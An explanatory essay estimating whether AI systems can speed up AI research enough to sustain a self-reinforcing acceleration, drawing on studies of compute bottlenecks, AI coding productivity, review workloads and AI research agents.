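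They find the strength of a loop by multiplying the proportional effects along it, as for k. When several loops run side by side, their strengths add up. A more capable AI system speeds up research, but it also brings in revenue, which buys computers and data. Suppose the loop through research has a strength of 0.6, the loop through revenue to larger training runs 0.3, and the loop through revenue to more computers for research 0.2. None would sustain an acceleration alone, but the total of 1.1 would. Davidson and other economists worked out the general version of this rule in 2026. The loops through revenue are slower because selling the product and building the data centres take time.

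*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two complications to a similar model. Only part of a gain in capability may survive the development of the next system, and an improvement speeds up research only after a delay.

An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose training a system involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would stop until somebody improved the other step. Cunningham and his colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where a program can check the result quickly, for example by measuring whether a piece of code runs faster. Judging a new design for a whole model takes much longer.

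AI systems might likewise become very good at improving algorithms without becoming as good at anything else. AI research would then speed up while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

### Are experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computers as well as people. In 2024 only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If ideas are easy to produce but testing them takes a lot of computing power, a million additional AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

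Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on researchers and half on experiments, and AI then gives it a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers. The standard formula's result depends heavily on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as much |
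| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 266 times as much |

Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would speed up progress 50-fold corresponds to an elasticity slightly above 1. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the actual elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computers. Their results were inconclusive, so none of the rows can be ruled out with much confidence.

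A shortage of computers could hold back research in a second way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms had raised efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest training runs but by only 1.5 times in small ones. If new algorithms help mainly on larger computers, a laboratory that stopped buying computers would soon run out of useful improvements, however many researchers it had. But the companies knew they would soon have bigger computers, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited those machines. If they had been short of computers, they might have found different algorithms.

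An experiment could settle more than another model about how research progress depends on labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each and comparing what they achieve, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computers, and with both.

### More code than software

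Programming offers the best evidence so far on whether faster work produces more results, because software companies record nearly every change to their code. It is also the activity Engelbart chose for his first prototype.

The early results conflicted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises controlled experiments in which people completed isolated programming tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Both METR results may be right, because the tools had improved a great deal in the meantime, but the survey recorded opinions. In some earlier studies of code-completion tools, developers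 felt more productive although the researchers could measure little or no effect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared three generations of tools. Programs that complete a line as the user types raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

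The gains shrank at each later stage.

| Stage | Increase with the latest tools | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Projects | 50% | MIT Sloan |
| Software releases | 30% | MIT Sloan |
| Total use of apps | None found | Demirer and colleagues |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Quartz (2026) reports that developers in the same study produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. In both accounts, most of the gain disappeared before it reached users. Measured in logarithms, which suit a chain of multiplied effects, releases rose about a quarter as much as commits.

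Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. Apps are a harsher test because people have limited time to use them and a better app may take users from an older one, so total use could stay level even if the software improved.

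### The work that moved to reviewers

Records from one software firm make it possible to see where the time went. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before it takes effect. The chief technology officer and colleagues obtained the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

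The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, as in the studies of BITNET. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. This pattern resembles the delay that Engelbart and David expected while people learn new methods.

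Two stricter calculations, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give increases of 14% and 18%. The first is marginally statistically significant and the second is not significant. The researchers think these figures understate an effect that grows with use. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

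The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in repositories started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That difference could matter for research, where new analyses often start from an empty file but long-running projects rarely do.

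Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company mostly dealt with this by letting AI do the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Review was a bottleneck, which the company removed partly by automating review and partly by doing less of it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But design faults can take years to appear, and nobody measured how valuable the additional code was. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted.

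Other programmers face the same problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, and evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. In research, the equivalent of a reviewer is whoever decides whether a result is true, and a wrong result can mislead everyone who builds on it.

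### What AI can do in AI research

The companies that build AI systems are in the best position to measure how much those systems help with research, and they publish some figures, though they have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey for its Claude Mythos Preview model, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

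None of these figures measures research progress. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose far more than releases, so an eightfold increase in lines could go with a much smaller gain in results. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. OpenAI's figure is better evidence that its researchers find the models worth using, because the computers have other valuable uses, but a tiny share that grows 100-fold may still be small.

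Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research projects. Its models from 2025 did better than the researchers in half of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview did better in 64%. This is more interesting than a count of lines, because earlier computers left such choices to people. However, a choice within an existing project is easier to judge than the choice of project. On benchmarks, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failed at complicated debugging.

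*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers gave the agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results. The researchers call this method a shadow evaluation.

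The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. This looks much like the division of labour that Licklider proposed, except that the machine now prepares far more. If engineering used to take most of a researcher's time, the agents could save a lot of it. But two papers is a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own. The test also covers only agents from mid-2026, and newer ones might do better on the same questions.

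One study found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of people, while another found that AI systems failed in execution as well as judgement. AI's weakness in research is therefore not simply a lack of ideas. However, the experts rated ideas on paper, whereas the shadow evaluations asked agents to turn an idea into an answer.

### How strong is the feedback now?

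Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, 10% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient, and algorithms that are 10% more efficient add about 0.6 points to the index. The whole loop is therefore

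k = 1 × (proportional gain in research effort per point) × 6.5.

For k to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

One estimate of the actual gain spreads the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That is about 9% a point, which gives a feedback strength, k, of about 0.56. Feedback this strong would more than double the first gain but could not sustain an acceleration.

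The result depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers, as one can see by changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | k |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points | 0.56 |
| The gain applies only to salaries, a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 times | 1.18 |
| Half of the gain, in logarithms, came from the last 4 points | 1.13 |

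The second row accounts for research's need for computers, which do not become more productive when a programmer works faster. The share of a third comes from an older estimate of what companies spent on training models. The tenfold figure in the third row is from Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and covers the entire process of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only its initial training. With both changes, k is about 0.4. The last row is only an illustration, but Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more to research than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

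Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. If the 100-fold increase that OpenAI reported makes up a significant part of its research, the companies are putting in much more effort for the same progress. The return to research would then be below 1, and each point would have to add more than 15%.

A laboratory could directly measure how much a new model affects its researchers' progress. When it finishes the model, it could give it to a random half of its researchers, leave the other half with the previous model for a few months, and compare how far their projects advance. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial of this kind.
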